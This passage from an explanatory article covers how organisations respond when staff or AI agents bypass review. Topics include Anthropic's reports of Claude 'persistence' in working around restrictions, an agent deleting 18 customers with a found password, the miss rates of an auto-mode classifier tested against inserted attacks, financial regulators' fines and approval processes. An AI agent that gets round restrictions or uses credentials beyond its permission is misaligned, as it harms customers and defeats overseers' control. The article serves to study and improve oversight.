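Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which makes its account harder to check. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not report how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs showed the behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude does such things once in a hundred tasks or once in a million.

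Most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably detect the behaviour. This disrupts some evaluations that deliberately used the internet to grade Claude on real-world tasks.

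Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in its October report. That test is necessary, but the engineers who built the tools presumably knew those cases. Anthropic tested auto mode more rigorously. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. This was a much better test of how the classifier handles unfamiliar attacks than re-running only the shared ones would have been. On the separate set, auto mode caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

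### Punishing the people responsible

Once an organisation has closed the bypass, it has to decide how to discourage people from finding another, and many managers' first instinct is to punish someone.

US financial regulators have penalised firms whose staff bypassed oversight channels. Securities firms must keep their business messages so that supervisors and regulators can examine them, but staff at many firms were discussing business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones. In December 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In September 2022, sixteen Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion, and the CFTC imposed about $710 million more in penalties.

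The SEC found the practice at all sixteen firms and at several levels of seniority, including supervisors and senior executives. A junior banker whose boss texts about a deal will probably answer by text, whatever the compliance manual says. Fining the firm makes sense in that situation because it reaches the people who set the example. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Morgan Stanley had also penalised individual employees, by amounts from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million, depending partly on their seniority and how many messages they had sent.

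Nobody has a reliable count of the messages people sent outside the record, so it is hard to say how well the fines worked. In August 2024, another 26 firms agreed to pay about $393 million in settlements with the SEC, but such cases partly concern old conduct, so they don't show that the first fines failed to deter anyone. The fines did give firms a reason to offer a better alternative, and some banks have since provided messaging apps that work much like the ordinary ones but keep a copy of the messages.

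The main danger of punishing people for bypassing review is that they stop admitting it. Suppose a company's staff bypass review 100 times a year. The company finds 20 of these cases in its logs, and staff report 40% of the other 80, so it learns of 52 and misses 48. Suppose it then starts punishing people, and bypasses fall to 70. It finds 14 of them in its logs, but staff report only 5% of the rest, so it learns of about 17 and misses 53. Recorded bypasses have fallen by two-thirds, but actual bypasses have fallen by less than a third, and the number of hidden cases has risen.

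These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on how bypasses are detected. If reconciliation reveals 90% of bypasses without anyone's help, the same drop in reporting leaves the number of hidden cases almost unchanged, at about six or seven, and the company still benefits from fewer bypasses. The SEC's investigation didn't rely on confessions either, since the firms had to collect messages from the phones of a sample of their staff. Punishment therefore works best where detection doesn't depend on the people who could be punished, and where those people had a practical way to follow the rule.

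Regulators can also preserve some of the incentive to report. In September 2024, the SEC imposed no fine on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank with the same record-keeping failures, because it had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. A company could likewise treat staff leniently if they admit a bypass and severely if they conceal one. But staff will trust this policy only after they see a colleague benefit from it.

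### Adding approvals

Adding another approval is easier than punishing anyone and looks decisive to the board. The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, from Google's DORA research team, gives some evidence on whether it helps. The team surveyed nearly 1,000 people who worked in software or alongside it. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers" if their organisations required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes to live software in advance. The researchers found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

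The first finding is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured performance by how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and how many changes fail. An extra approval slows a change almost by definition, so slow teams will be common where they are required to get one. Only 12% of all respondents were low performers, so low performers can have made up at most about 31% of those with external approval.

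The second finding matters more for safety, because reducing failures is the usual reason for such approvals. But the survey can't show that approvals have no effect. Respondents described their own organisations at one point in time, and they may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them partly by asking people to pass the survey on. An organisation with fragile systems may also have added approvals because its changes kept failing. Approvals could then have reduced its failures without making it look better than its peers. The survey also had no question about how often people went around the process.

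DORA recommended having colleagues review changes during development, with automated tests to catch errors early. A colleague who works on the same program is more likely to notice a mistake than a board that reviews thirty changes in an afternoon.

In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that the automated reviewer let through. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Commands that fool one reviewer seem more likely to fool the other, so a second approval may add much less protection than the second reviewer's overall catch rate suggests.

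A second approver is worth adding when they know something the first doesn't and see few enough requests to read them. For example, the finance team could approve deletions of customers with unpaid invoices. But if every deletion needs a second signature, people will wait longer, and each approver may assume the other has checked. The longer wait then leads to more actions bypassing review entirely.

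An extra approver would not have protected the 18 customers, because the agent never asked the first one for approval. An approval rule can stop only the requests that reach it, so a company that responds to a bypass by adding approvals does not prevent the same bypass from happening again.

### Making the reviewed route easier

The third strategy is to remove the reason for bypassing review. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode to keep tired engineers from skipping the checks. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, and Anthropic published it the day it announced that auto mode would become the default.

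*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's longer article on its customers, gives a slightly different reason. In it, Martin Emde of Gusto's developer tools team says that permission fatigue had slowed the team down. Another Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, gives a reason closer to the first: he wanted the hands-off pace of the mode that skips permission prompts, without the risk that a bad instruction or hostile text would slip through. Both reasons may be true, but neither article reports how many of Gusto's engineers skipped the checks before the change or do so now.

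Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a refusal by auto mode. This shows that auto mode sometimes intervened, but not whether its refusals were right. Kunsman says that when it stopped an agent, the agent had been drifting from the original request.

Engineers at the self-driving vehicle company Nuro hated approving prompts, but skipping them was too dangerous for the company to allow. Before auto mode existed, an engineer named Kai Zhou had begun building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nuro was lucky that the workaround was a safer form of review, since an impatient engineer could more easily have switched the prompts off.

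None of these companies relies on auto mode alone. When working on live infrastructure, Kunsman switches it off and checks every action by hand. Gusto sends its agents' calls to outside tools through a controlled proxy, and Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Because auto mode makes routine work easier, these engineers have more patience for checking the few actions that need it.

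Easier review can also hide bypassing by changing what counts as a bypass. Suppose engineers delete 200 customers a week without approval, and the company responds by exempting any deletion of fewer than 50 customers at a time. If every deletion qualifies, recorded bypasses fall to zero, but nobody reviews any more deletions than before. A company should therefore count every unreviewed action, including those the rules now exempt. Magnussen similarly warns that letting employees build their own workflows would be "very dangerous" without records of what the agents do.

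When people bypass review to get legitimate work done, the best remedy is an easier approved route. This does little about someone who bypasses review to hide what they are doing, because they want to avoid being examined at all. It also won't stop an agent that will use any password it finds, unless the company removes the password too.

In the case of the 18 customers, the company should first take away the password and find out why the agent wanted it. If the approved route was down or took half an hour, the company should fix that before disciplining anyone for keeping a spare password in a settings file. Once the approved route can handle an urgent deletion in five minutes, an engineer who saves the new password in another file will have much less excuse, and colleagues will accept a penalty more easily.
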